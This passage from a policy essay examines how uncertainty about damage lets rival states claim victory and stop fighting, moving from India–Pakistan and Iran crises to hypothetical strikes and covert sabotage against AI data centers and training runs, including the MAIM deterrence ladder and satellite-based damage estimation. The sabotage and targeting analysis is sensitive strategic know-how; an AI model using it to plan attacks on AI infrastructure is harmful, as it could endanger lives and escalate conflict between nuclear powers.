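There are also few cases to learn from. By Clary's count, nuclear-armed states have fought serious, deadly clashes with each other only three times: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. The exchange at al-Asad ended the same way even though Iran had no nuclear weapons, which shows that fear of a conventional war can be enough to stop the fighting.

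The remaining rival explanation is that both sides had done what they set out to do. India declared its operation finished after the raid in 2016. After Balakot it called its strike "non-military", and in May 2025 it said it would respond only if Pakistan attacked. Clary reads the May 7 strikes as a signal to Pakistan more than an attempt to weaken militant groups, and an attacker that wants to send a signal has succeeded once the weapons land. Pakistan may also have achieved its aim on May 10, once it had launched its missiles. Iran chose Al Udeid because almost any missile fired at the base would count as a response.

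It is hard to tell whether limited aims or dual victory claims stopped the fighting, because a leader with limited aims can nearly always claim success. The two explanations are easier to distinguish when the attacker wants something large. In June 2025 the United States wanted to end Iran's ability to build a bomb. Both sides claimed success and the damage was heavily disputed, but the calm lasted only eight months. Disputed damage did not keep the peace when the United States still cared about what it had failed to destroy.

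On this evidence, limited aims were probably the main reason some clashes ended cleanly. American pressure seems to have determined when the two South Asian crises ended, and nuclear weapons made both governments more willing to listen. Disputed damage made some of these endings easier to defend at home, most clearly for Iran in 2020 and India in 2019, but there is no good evidence in any case that it was the reason a leader stopped.

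### What experiments show about backing down

Survey experiments can show, within limits, how a public would have reacted if its leader had told a different story, which historical cases can't show. Researchers give different versions of a crisis to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Several of these experiments asked Chinese citizens about backing down.

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, used a survey experiment from 2015 about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They measured how much respondents approved of a leader who simply made concessions, then compared this baseline with groups that heard the leader give a reason or change the terms. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader did any of the following:

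- pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force
- said that China is a peaceful nation
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats.

Respondents knew that their leader had conceded and approved more when they heard a respectable reason, so the reasons that worked did not require confusion about the facts. This agrees with the American–Chinese settlements, which depended on their wording. The result for American threats also suggests why a mediator might prefer to apply pressure in private. A Chinese leader might be able to accept a request from the UN that he could not accept from an American admiral.

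In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Dafoe used two survey experiments in China to study the threats leaders make earlier in a crisis. One used an invented scenario, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, so something like Fearon's audience costs exists in an authoritarian state too. But they approved of bluster, or vague threats the government never carried out. Pakistan's promise in 2019 to respond "at a time and place of its choosing" sounded similarly vague, but Pakistan carried it out the next morning.

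The experiment closest to a dual victory claim is about tariffs. In *Win-Win Deescalation*, Koo and Quek (2024) tested "win frames", which present a step back as a victory, on the Chinese public during the trade war with the United States. Some frames made people feel that China had won and made backing down less politically damaging for the government. But when the United States used the same frames, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort to calm the dispute, even if the United States was the one backing down.

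This weakens the case that both sides can claim victory at once. It suggests that the two claims work best when neither public pays much attention to the other side's. Indians and Pakistanis mostly watched their own media in 2019 and 2025, so each public may have heard little of the other side's claim. China's government can censor foreign news, but it would find it hard to hide an American president's posts completely, and Americans can freely read Chinese statements.

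A story that convinces the public at home may not convince audiences abroad. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarizes experiments that Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago ran in Japan about its real dispute with China. Strategies that made backing down less politically damaging at home also limited the damage to the country's reputation in the eyes of its own public, but they generally did not change how the outside audience judged it. This is Schelling's problem of two audiences again, and it fits Pakistan's decision to fight on after May 7, when it had impressed its own people but perhaps not India.

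A government can also make it easier for its opponent to retreat. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) tested three ways of doing this: reassuring the opponent, appealing to shared norms and making a counterthreat. All three reduced public disapproval of backing down. The counterthreat result seems inconsistent with the finding that American threats made concessions less popular in China. This may be because the earlier finding came from a scenario about a dispute with Japan, in which the United States was an outsider interfering, but the experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

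China's government can shape the pressure on itself as well. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that because protests are risky for an authoritarian government and hard to repress, foreigners can read its choice to allow or stifle them as a signal. China let people protest after the Belgrade bombing and prevented protests after the Hainan collision. According to Good Authority, Chinese police also suppressed protests during disputes with the Philippines in 2012 and Vietnam in 2014, as Beijing tends to do when it wants room to maneuver. If so, Chinese leaders partly control public anger and may be less constrained by it than they claim.

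These findings should be applied to missile strikes with caution, because people answering a survey about tariffs or an imagined island dispute haven't just watched a funeral on television. The Chinese and Japanese results also may not carry over to India and Pakistan, where people with a long history of war between them followed real attacks hour by hour. The experiments tested different explanations for backing down, but they did not test the claim the theory depends on, that people accept a retreat more readily when the damage is uncertain.

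### Why people misjudge who won

*Failing to Win* (2006), by the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney, describes two ways people judge who won a war or crisis. One is to keep score by comparing what each side gained with what it wanted. But people's judgments also depend on what they expected beforehand, which events were most vivid, and how leaders and the media presented those events. Johnson and Tierney call this "match-fixing" because it can decide the verdict regardless of the score.

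One of their cases is the Tet Offensive of 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. The attackers suffered very heavy losses and failed to hold the cities or start a general uprising. Many Americans still saw it as a defeat for the United States, partly because their government had told them the enemy was nearly beaten. By contrast, Americans celebrated the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodia had seized. Forty-one Americans died in the operation, about as many as there were sailors to save, and Cambodia was already releasing the crew.

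In both cases, people could be badly wrong about who had won even when many of the facts were available. This weakens the argument that both sides can claim victory because the damage is disputed. That argument assumes that published evidence narrows what people believe, so that a verified count would embarrass one side. If expectations and vivid images matter more, a verified count may change few minds. Modi's approval rose in 2019 while satellite analysts were reporting that the bombs had missed. In May 2025, Indians saw images of smoking air bases, while Pakistanis saw images of wrecked jets.

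It also means that a leader cannot rely on a good military result to be seen as the winner. Tet was a military success for the United States that looked like a failure because officials had promised too much. India and Pakistan avoided this in 2025 by promising very little. A government that has told its people a strike will end a threat for good has set a high A, and later confusion over the damage may not help if the threat visibly continues.

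### What it costs to let both sides win

If both governments believe their own claims, both may expect to do well next time. Political scientists often explain war as a failure of bargaining, and this kind of optimism can make bargaining fail. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. If one thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, it expects to gain 60 points from a war. If the other thinks its own chance is 60 percent, it expects to gain 50. Together they expect 110 points, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

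Now suppose both had learned from the last clash that their chances were 60 and 40 percent. They would expect 50 and 30 points from fighting, so a settlement would give them 20 more points to divide than fighting would. Rivals can learn this from a clash with a clear result, though only through terrible losses. If each can believe that it won, they have suffered many of those losses without learning anything.

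The record in South Asia fits this worry. India went further in 2019 than in 2016, and further again in 2025. The two sides drew opposite lessons from Balakot. The Stimson Center's essay on that crisis predicted that both would use force in graduated steps next time because neither wanted to back down from its public position. Clary expects the crises to keep getting more severe.

After May 2025, both governments also tied a leader's standing to the belief that their country had won, which will make it harder for either to admit later that its last operation went badly. *Legacies of the four-day Indo-Pakistan war* (Ali, 2025) describes Modi's announcement of a "new normal", in which India would answer terrorist attacks with force and no longer distinguish between militants and the states that sponsor them. Modi called the ceasefire a pause. Pakistan promoted its army chief, Munir, to field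 marshal, a rank he holds for life, citing his leadership in the fighting.

White adds a reason that has little to do with what anyone believes. India has already hit Muridke and Bahawalpur, the two militant sites that were easiest to justify to its public. After another attack, it may feel it has to hit a more sensitive target, such as a Pakistani intelligence or military facility. Pakistan may mobilize earlier because it has seen missiles reach its air bases. White also doubts both governments' belief that they were carefully managing the risks, because much of what they did looked improvised.

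The escalation from 2016 to 2025 has several possible causes, and dual victory claims are only one. Clary notes that the fighting in 2025 involved several weapons that neither country had in 2019. A side that knows it lost may also prepare to go further next time, and he expects setbacks on both sides to drive what they buy. Some experimental evidence also counts against the bargaining explanation. In laboratory games that the University of Hong Kong page describes, Quek found that private information made no significant difference to conflict when power was about to shift. Conflict rose sharply when players couldn't commit to keeping an agreement. If that holds for real governments, clearer knowledge of who won would help less than the example above suggests.

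Even so, a worse crisis later may be better than a wider war now. After the 2019 crisis ended, India and Pakistan went six years without an air strike on each other, and in that time they negotiated a ceasefire on the Line of Control that held for about four years. A leader in a crisis can't know whether there will be another one, and will reasonably give more weight to the missiles that are ready to launch. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died in May 2025. A war fought until one side admitted defeat would have killed far more, even if neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

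This reply is most convincing for 2019, when India would have found it hard to stop if its voters had believed the bombs hit only trees. It is weaker for May 2025. If American pressure and limited aims would have ended that fighting anyway, the confusion over losses helped very little, and both countries are still left with the lessons they drew from it.

Governments might avoid part of this problem by letting their publics keep a flattering story while their armed forces privately find out what happened. India's air force seems to have done some of this after Balakot, since it went into the next clash ready to publish satellite images. The essay in South Asian Voices recommends that both countries plan such stories before a crisis and set up real-time fact-checking. These proposals conflict, because a fast enough fact-checker could disprove the story a leader needs in order to stop fighting.

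## What outsiders could learn about damage to an AI data center

A strike on an AI data center would probably leave plenty of evidence for fact-checkers. The sites are enormous, and outsiders already watch many of them by satellite. They could probably confirm within days that a strike had wrecked a building, but not how far the strike had set back the AI project that used the building.

### What the peacetime records show

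The research group Epoch AI keeps a detailed public record of the largest sites. Its announcement of the record, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), explains that big AI data centers are easy to find because their chips give off so much heat. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands outside or on the roof, where it is hard to hide.

By late 2026 Epoch AI covered just under 100 data centers, most of them in the United States. Together they could run more than 15 gigawatts of computing equipment. Their total power draw, including cooling and other overheads, could be well over the 11 gigawatts that New York City uses at its peak. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its records cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though it thinks the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent.

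Epoch AI estimates a site's size by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite photographs, because the heat those units can remove is close to the power the computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, it found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same figure.

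Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans when seen from above, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

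The records also describe a site's capacity better than they describe who uses it and for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative.

After a strike, these records would give investigators a picture of the site from before the attack and an estimate of what had been in the building. No one would have either for an unlisted site.

### Light, radar and heat

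According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can pick out data halls, generators and electrical substations in ordinary satellite photographs at 50 centimeters per pixel or better. Counting the small fans on some cooling units takes a sharper picture. Such images would easily show a collapsed roof or a burnt row of generators, but they can't show chips or anything else indoors.

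Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images of data centers are. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the images don't show the chips but argues that they are still a good check on construction and company announcements. It found that announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis did not always match the images. Satellite images are therefore useful for tracking growth, but they help less after a strike, when people mainly want to know what happened to the chips.

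Clouds and smoke can block a photograph, but radar satellites work through both, and at night. Analysts compare the radar echoes from before and after an attack, because a collapsed building reflects radio waves differently from an intact one. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, used free data from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Like photography, radar can miss a fire that guts a hall but leaves the roof standing, because the echo may hardly change.

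Heat is a better sign of activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a data center is running. But few outsiders could fly a drone over a bombed site in wartime, and free thermal images from satellites are usually too coarse to measure one hall precisely. A hall may also be cold only because someone switched it off, as firefighters did at Amazon's site in the Emirates.

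### Power, networks and users

A one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, so the grid operator would notice at once if it stopped drawing power. But grid operators rarely publish what a single customer uses, and some sites generate their own power. Smaller changes are hard to interpret even with data on the site's power use. Epoch AI puts average power use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a drop of a few percent could easily be routine.

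Anyone can test whether internet addresses at a site still respond. This works fairly well for a public cloud region, which has many addresses that outsiders can reach. But the chips in a training cluster exchange data over a private network, so the test shows at most that the site's outside connection works. Governments can also cut that connection. Iran imposed a near-total communications blackout early in 2026, and during a blackout investigators can't use this test to tell a destroyed site from a disconnected one.

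Customers are the fastest source of information about damage to a cloud site, as Amazon's outage showed, but a closed training cluster may have no customers. Many large sites fall between the two, because companies can use the same data center to train models and to run them for the public. If a strike destroyed machines that answered users' questions, people would notice slow or failed replies. The company could then reassign chips from training to serve those users. The public would see a short outage, while most of the damage would be to the training of an unannounced model.

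### Companies, leaks and censors

In the United States, a large loss would eventually appear in the owner's accounts. One building at Stargate Abilene, an Oracle site in Texas that OpenAI uses, can draw about 147 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that building and its contents would cost about $4.4 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment. Listed companies have to report losses that matter to investors. A very large owner might decide that losing one building did not need an immediate announcement, but it would find it hard to leave the loss out of its next results.

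Accounts give the loss in money but not in training time, which even the owner may not know. Oracle could count its ruined machines, but only OpenAI would know what they had been doing, and rental agreements of this kind are often secret.

Outsiders have less to work with in China. They can study at least some large sites from above, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on one that Huawei runs at Horinger. But Chinese substations are often indoors, and fewer permits may be available to check an estimate against. Censorship would matter most after the first day. When chemicals exploded at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin in 2015, killing more than 160 people, residents' videos spread around the world within hours. The authorities then closed or suspended dozens of websites for spreading rumors. The authorities would probably fail to hide a big fire near a city,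 but they might well stop engineers and repair crews from describing what they found afterwards. At a remote site, there might be no bystanders to film the fire.

Other countries besides China would do this too. Columbia Journalism Review reports that during the 2026 war, Gulf governments detained dozens of residents and foreigners while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Americans can film and publish more freely, but their government also acknowledged less damage to its bases than satellite images showed.

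A leak could get around most of these limits, since employees and officials may know which machines and files survived. But an early leak may contain only a rough estimate, and officials can respond with a different estimate, as they did over Fordow.

### How access to the pictures shrank in 2026

In the first days of the Iran war, journalists relied heavily on Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land daily. On March 2 CNN published images of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six Americans, before the Pentagon had given details. Other outlets used images and videos to show that the United States had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this, but by April news organizations were reporting that a US military investigation had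 reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists.

On March 6 the satellite firm Planet began holding back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours. The delay did not cover Iran (TRT World, *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours*, 2026). Four days later Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases (Arana, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). On April 4 it told customers that the US government had asked every satellite image provider to withhold images of the region indefinitely. The Wire reported that Planet agreed and backdated the hold to March 9, though it would still release some images case by case.

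Even the first delay, of 96 hours, would have outlasted the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025, which ran about 89 hours from the first Indian strike to Trump's announcement of a ceasefire. Planet would not have released any pictures taken during the fighting until it was over.

Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, also restricted images, but said that it had set its own rules and that the government had not contacted it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Vantor had long refused to distribute pictures of American and allied bases. Both companies have a strong reason to listen to the US government, their largest customer.

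SatNews' *Silicon Valley Space Week Speaker Focus* (2026) notes that in this case the White House asked and did not have to issue an order. Since 1992, US law has let the government restrict what licensed companies release, a power known as shutter control, but the government has never formally used it. An update in 2020 said that restrictions should cover the smallest area and the shortest time necessary, a test that a voluntary request apparently did not have to meet.

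The stated purpose was to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. Some officials and members of Congress suspected that it had done so, but Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the magazine that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem. He guessed that the longer hold came from embarrassment over what the images had revealed. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Gohd (2026) reported that Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space security, thought the hold would affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. The motive remains unproven, but Lair's point about timing is strong. A two-week-old picture is of little use for hitting troops who move, though it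 could still help an enemy aim at a fixed building.

The restrictions later reached Europe's free satellite data. In July the Council of the EU (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for one part of the Gulf of Oman. The United States had requested it on May 26, according to Geoawesome. By then Planet was relaxing its own hold, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access as only partly restored.

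### What investigators and governments could still see

The hold slowed investigators but did not stop them. In May the *Washington Post* identified damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, many more than the government had acknowledged. The reporters started with pictures that Iran had published to advertise its success. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, explains that they located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images. They also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures did not show.

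Other investigators bought pictures from the French company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese firms quickly offered pictures of the same places after American companies stopped supplying them. Reuters used free European images to find a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal.

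These substitutes would work less well for a data center. Sentinel-2's sharpest images show about 10 meters per pixel, which is enough to see a huge oil spill and could confirm that a large roof had burned, but could not reveal a small hole. The *Post*'s count also came more than two months into the war. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while people are still arguing over what happened.

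Governments with their own satellites do not need to wait for a company's permission. The Emirates has five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimeters. Kelevitch points out that Washington cannot switch them off, although a Finnish company helped build them. China and the United States have far larger fleets of spy satellites, and either would probably have its own pictures of a bombed site within hours or days.

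A restriction like the one in 2026 would therefore keep the public in doubt longer than the two governments. It might not last, because an attacker that wants credit can publish its own pictures, as India did in May 2025 and Iran did in 2026. The United States could ask American companies to hide damage in Texas, but it could not make Chinese companies do the same.

### What no picture would show

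Even a government with perfect photographs would have to estimate how many chips a strike had destroyed. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, a factor of 1.4, a hall thought to hold 20,000 chips could easily hold 14,000 or 28,000. The computing power lost would also depend on the type of chip. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, can run more electrical load than Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about a third more computing power. Roof damage would be an unreliable guide to chip damage, because some chips may still work under a broken roof and smoke or water may have ruined others under an intact one.

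The model is easier to save than the machines. During training, developers regularly store checkpoints, copies of the model from which they can resume. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up two terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training may be several times larger, but it still fits on a few hard drives, so the owner could keep copies on several continents. Finding one copy would not show whether there are others, whereas inspectors can at least weigh uranium and look for missing containers.

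How much progress is lost depends on the age of the newest surviving checkpoint, which outsiders cannot see. The delay also depends on spare capacity elsewhere. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, more than half of the world's AI computing is missing from its records. Even at listed sites, outsiders may not know how many chips are idle or how many the owner could take from other work.

The following example is invented. A company trains a model in five identical halls, and the run should take 100 days. A strike on day 60 leaves a hole in one roof and destroys every machine below it. The remaining work would have taken all five halls another 40 days, or 200 hall-days, where a hall-day is what one hall does in a day. Suppose that training speed is proportional to the number of halls, which is generous because real clusters often lose more speed than that when machines drop out. Then

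delay = days stopped + (200 + hall-days to redo) ÷ halls running − 40.

| What outsiders can't see | Days stopped | Hall-days to redo | Halls running | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh checkpoint survives, and the owner has a spare hall elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 days |
| A fresh checkpoint survives, but there is no spare hall | 10 | 0 | 4 | 20 days |
| Smoke and water have also ruined two other halls | 30 | 0 | 2 | 90 days |
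| As in the row above, and the newest surviving checkpoint is from day 20 | 30 | 200 | 2 | 190 days |

The roof looks the same in all four cases, but the delay ranges from three days to more than six months. Heat and power readings over the following weeks might show how many halls were running again, which would help distinguish the second case from the third. They would not distinguish the third from the fourth, because two halls give off the same heat whether they do new work or repeat old work. Outsiders would also need to know when the company had planned to finish, and companies rarely publish that date.

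## Whether a strike on AI data centers would leave both sides a way to stop

India could accept that kind of doubt after Balakot because it mainly wanted to show that it would hit back. A government that bombed an AI data center to gain time would find that doubt harder to ignore.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for threatening such attacks. It concerns superintelligence, which Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that built it alone might dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project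 that came close, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to race ahead. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think it already exists.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model, its training data or the training process.
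3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Armed forces strike the data centers, though the authors think this is probably unnecessary.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already urged governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wanted such strikes to enforce an international ban on the most powerful AI, whereas MAIM relies on rivals acting on their own.

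Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that, to keep the standoff stable, governments should spell out the escalation ladder in advance and make each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that the others know. A cyberattack on a training run would then be less likely to look like the start of a general war. They recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would endanger fewer people. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, their summary of the paper for an online forum, adds that states could use their ability to attack each other's projects as leverage to demand transparency.

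### Stokes's report and the reactions to it

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, but doesn't predict when it will arrive.

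The report's summary lists nine recommendations and does not mention bombing. They include running an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Press coverage focused on what Stokes wrote about force, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

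In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes discusses strikes on the sites that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before China has finished building it. He warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that he considers this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

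William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea "the height of recklessness". He objected that the United States would risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data center might later do.

The angriest Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, the former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and hit American bases and American-owned data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he said would cost only a few hundred million yuan. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said he did not want a war and hoped harsh threats would prevent one.

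Hu stressed that he was speaking as a retired journalist and noted that officials on both sides avoid discussing such a showdown in public. Other responses were milder. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) presented the proposal as a sign that the United States was getting desperate, with comments from the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, pointed out that a think tank does not make government policy and argued that competition over technology is no reason to go to war.

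In August, 中华网 told Chinese readers in *伊朗打到美国的七寸了 精准打击数据中心* (2026) that data centers were America's weak spot in the Gulf and that Iran had found it. It reported that the United States and Israel had hit a bank's data center in Tehran, which the two countries said handled the Revolutionary Guards' pay. It also said satellite images showed heavy damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran fired missiles at them in July. If so, the missiles reached their targets, though the sites were already out of service.

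The two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). Stokes himself recommends such talks.

### Why critics doubt that MAIM would work like MAD

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that MAIM doesn't work like MAD. Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so the threat is punishment, and the retaliation doesn't have to stop anything. Under MAIM, an attack has to stop or at least slow a project, and the victim survives with its armed forces intact.

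The trigger for a strike is also harder to see than a missile launch, which is visible within minutes. An AI project may get closer to a dangerous capability over months without any obvious event, and Stokes acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may not be sudden or observable. An attacker that waits for proof may be too late, because the finished model can run on other machines. One that acts earlier has to bomb a rival based on a forecast, which Hartung objects to.

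Delaney writes that if the United States were ahead and AI improved over months or years, China would probably notice in time to respond, but a sudden breakthrough could catch it unprepared. He also doubts that superintelligence would quickly overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments can keep the computers that control their nuclear weapons off outside networks, and an attacker would have to neutralize the whole arsenal before its owner noticed and acted. A state that can still threaten nuclear retaliation has less reason to bomb a data center in desperation.

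Theft may be a safer way to catch up than a strike, because it leaves no physical damage for either government to explain. Wildeford thinks China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, since a model is a set of files. The United States would have a harder time stealing a Chinese one, at least at first. Stokes notes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were set up to collect technological secrets.

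Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever a rival's armed forces do with AI, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. A government that followed their advice would fear a rival's AI less, so it would have less need to know whether a strike had worked.

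### Three levels of attack

The ways to stop after a spoiled training run differ greatly from those after a bombing campaign. The table sorts them by the four kinds of doubt set out at the start, assuming the attacker keeps covert sabotage secret and acknowledges the other attacks.

| What could stay in doubt | Covert sabotage | One strike on a remote site | Campaign against many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
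| How much damage | a great deal, even to the victim | little about the building, more about the chips | less, because the total is so large |
| Who did it | yes, at least officially | no | no |
| Whether it was deliberate | yes, it may look like a fault | no | no |
| What the damage changed | yes | yes, for weeks or months | partly |

To illustrate how this changes the earlier condition, suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is the attacker and damage is the percentage of China's AI computing power that the attack removes. A spoiled training run counts as the computing power China used on it. L and H are again the lowest and highest losses the public can believe, A is the loss the attacker needs to claim, and D is the loss the defender can dismiss as minor.

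| Invented attack | L | H | A | D | Can both leaders claim success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | yes |
| One strike, as a punishment | 3 | 12 | 5 | 6 | yes |
| One strike, to stop a project | 3 | 12 | 10 | 6 | yes |
| Campaign against many sites | 35 | 60 | 40 | 6 | no |

The numbers don't show how much each loss would matter. Losing the only recent copy of a model could be worse than losing thousands of chips, and the public may care more about the deaths of engineers than about either.

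### Covert sabotage

Suppose American hackers corrupt a Chinese training run, and the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. The engineers might blame their own code for weeks. Washington would say nothing, so its A would be zero. If Beijing found out, it could call the failure a technical fault or never mention the run at all. Both governments would then keep the same secret, as the Americans and the Soviets did about the Soviet pilots who fought over Korea.

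According to Wilkins, Stokes thinks that cyberattacks on an AGI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The exit is less reliable if China attacks an American company. A company whose model failed after the attack might have to tell its investors, and a leak could reach Congress within days. The president would then have to explain the attack and why it had been kept quiet.

Covert sabotage also leaves the attacker least sure of the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their cyber operations, which have rarely been broad and lasting. He argues that AI could change this. For now, an attacker that corrupts a training run may not know whether the developers have noticed and restored an earlier copy of the model. If it thinks they have, it has a reason to try something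 more violent.

MAIM's requirement of common knowledge also makes secrecy harder. A government can announce that it is ready to sabotage dangerous projects and still refuse to discuss any particular failure. But if China has one obvious suspect, and that suspect has explained in advance what it would do, few people will believe a denial. Doubt about who was responsible will then last only until Beijing chooses to make an accusation.

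Announcing a readiness to sabotage data centers would also make accidents more dangerous. Large training runs often break down because of faulty chips or bad code, and when engineers can't find the cause, they may suspect the rival that made the threat. If their government secretly retaliates for an attack that never happened, the rival will see the retaliation as unprovoked. Pakistan's hidden drone attacks in 2025 caused a similar problem, because many Pakistanis saw India's response as the first attack.

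The government making the threat also takes a risk, because if it publicly promises to stop a rival's project and then does so in secret, its own people may think it backed down. By Fearon's reasoning, the clearer the promise, the more pressure the government faces to act visibly.

### One acknowledged strike on a remote site

Suppose instead that American missiles hit one large data center in a thinly populated part of China, and Washington announces the strike within the hour. Washington could not claim the strike was a mistake, as it did after bombing China's embassy in Belgrade. It would probably describe the attack much as India described its Balakot strike, saying that it had hit a single dangerous project, had spared China's armed forces and had no plans to go further.

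Beijing could believably reply by showing the burnt building, condemning the deaths of its engineers and saying that the project had copies of its model and was continuing elsewhere. Outsiders could confirm the fire but could not easily disprove the rest of Beijing's account. In the table's terms, Washington could point to a loss as high as 12 percent while Beijing admitted to 3 percent.

This works only if the Chinese public and leadership would tolerate some loss from an open attack. If Hu's view prevailed, any strike would count as a declaration of war and D would be zero. Even a loss of 3 percent would then be too much, and uncertainty about the chips wouldn't help. China's government is freer to hold back as long as it hasn't adopted his position. Pakistan's army gave up some of that freedom in 2016, when it promised to respond strongly to any future raid on its soil. A similar promise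 from Beijing might better deter an attack, but it would make the aftermath harder to manage if deterrence failed.

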